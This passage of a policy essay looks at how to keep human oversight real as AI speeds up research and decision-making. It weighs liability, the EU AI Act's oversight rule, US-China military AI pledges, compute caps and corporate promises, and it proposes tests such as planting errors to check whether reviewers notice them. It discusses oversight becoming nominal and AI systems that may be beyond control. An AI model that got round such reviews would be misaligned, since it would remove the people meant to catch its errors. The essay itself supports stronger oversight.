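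In Cotra's scenario, researchers are still in the loop, but each does ten days of work in a day. If a researcher still spends an hour a day checking results, each result gets about a tenth of the attention it did before. She would have to spend about ten hours a day checking to be as careful as she used to be.

People still seem to contribute judgement that AI lacks. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. So researchers may be hard to replace in choosing what to study and deciding what a result means. But as AI speeds up the rest of the work, these steps will slow research the most, so companies will try hardest to automate them.

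Outsiders can't see how far this has gone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, where readers would look to learn how much the work still depends on people.

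Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation. Cotra explains that the company meets it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. This threshold gives a useful warning about speed, but it doesn't measure whether researchers still understand and direct the work.

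### Making it expensive to leave people out

If competition pushes people out of the loop, one response is to change when companies must pay for harm. In ordinary negligence cases, someone who has been harmed must show that the company was careless. A human reviewer's signature helps the company's defence, so a company can benefit from keeping a reviewer who does nothing else. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the harm even if it was careful. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes strict liability for developers of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would get a safe harbour from that liability.

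Suppose a company could save £1 million a year by dismissing its reviewers, but this would raise the yearly chance of a £200 million accident by one percentage point. Under strict liability, the company would face an extra £2 million a year in expected damages, so it would keep them. If dismissing them raised the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the extra damages would be £200,000 a year, and the company would dismiss them. Liability therefore protects the jobs of people who prevent enough harm to justify their cost, but not those of people employed to give consent or judge what is fair.

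Courts would enforce liability, and insurers might act earlier by charging more for systems that nobody supervises. A lawsuit could also force a company to hand over records showing how long reviewers spent on each case, how often they refused, and whether they noticed errors planted to test them. But liability does little when victims can't trace the harm, like patients who never learn why they ranked low on a priority list. It also fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

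A law that requires human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, works more directly. If every company in a country must keep the human step, none gains an advantage over the others by skipping it. Regulators could inspect the same records and plant their own false entries. They could easily identify officials who spend six minutes on a batch that takes ten hours to read. But inspectors need access that the company can't restrict. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic, yet the company decided what METR could publish.

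Such a law would also come under pressure if AI became clearly better than the people it protected. Kapoor and colleagues already call bans on AI legal advice an obstacle to progress. The ministry's patients might feel the same about a review that delayed their treatment by ten hours without changing it.

### Promises between governments

A national law doesn't bind rivals abroad, and in war a slower decision can mean defeat. The talks between the American and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen in November 2026 are important for this reason, but the accounts of them leave much unclear.

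US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for humans in any military decision made by AI, and also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. The first statement would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might leave out everything short of a large attack. He later said that no major operation should be launched without a human involved, which is closer to the second. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

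China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His call covers more than weapons but is even less specific. China had already used the phrase "always under human control" in its account of the September summit (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). President Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two governments may agree that humans should be in charge of military AI and still disagree about whether any rule should require it.

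No outside body could enforce the agreement, so each government would have to keep its own promise and watch for signs that the other was breaking it. Detecting violations would be harder than counting missiles, because a satellite can photograph a launcher but can't show whether an officer read the screen before pressing a button. If a weapon regularly responded to new targets faster than a person can react, that would show that no one was judging each target. A slower response would prove much less, since a system could be programmed to wait ten seconds before firing.

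The two governments could exchange records from exercises that show how often officers rejected an AI's recommendation, though each would find it hard to trust the other's records. They could raise the subject through an AI safety channel, which they agreed to set up in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the November agreement. That would be easier to believe if either side could check whether the other had kept the human step, because each has a strong reason to remove it if it suspects that the other has done so.

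### Limits on what companies build

Aguirre, a physicist, doesn't think anyone could control an AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He argues that humanity should not build one, rather than rely on people to supervise it. He would still allow systems with one or two of these properties, such as a brilliant system for designing drugs or a general assistant that needs constant supervision. He calls these tools, and he leaves room for humanity to choose to build something more powerful once it knows how to do so safely.

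He would enforce this by limiting computing power. Governments would require companies to report how much computation they use to train and run AI, and would set hard caps on both. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could have those companies build the limits into the hardware. The cap on running AI would limit how far AI could outpace the people who oversee it, which would hold down s in the ministry's sum.

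This proposal is the easiest to enforce, since chips are physical objects and few factories can make them. But the caps would have to keep falling because, as Cotra's calculation assumes, discoveries let developers get more ability from the same computing power. If discoveries doubled what a given amount of computation could do, regulators would have to halve the cap to keep AI at the same level of ability. Countries outside the agreement might also build their own chips, so Aguirre expects lasting limits to need international agreements.

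A cap on computing power also doesn't measure autonomy. A company could stay under the limit and connect several permitted tools to run a warehouse without human help, as Branwen's argument would predict. Regulators could test for this by running a copy of the system, where mistakes do no harm, without human input for a day. If the copy still processed orders as usual, the people had been doing little more than giving permission, whatever the company called its product.

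Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposes a limit that companies would set for themselves. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes advanced AI that stays controllable and "unequivocally subordinate to humanity". He wants to build superintelligence for particular domains, such as medical diagnosis, and avoid an unbounded system with total autonomy. He admits that nobody yet has reassuring answers about how to contain or align such systems.

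His aim resembles Aguirre's, but he names no regulator, court or treaty that would hold Microsoft to the promise. The company's directors could enforce it, and so could customers if they cared enough to leave. Both would face the same trade-off as the ministry if a competitor offered a faster system with no people in it. The wording is also loose, because an AI could make nearly every decision in a hospital without having total autonomy.

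Microsoft could make the promise testable by stating in advance which decisions its medical AI may never make alone. It could also publish how often doctors changed the AI's decisions and let outsiders test whether those doctors would notice planted mistakes. If doctors almost never changed anything and missed most of the planted mistakes, the AI would not be subordinate to them in practice.
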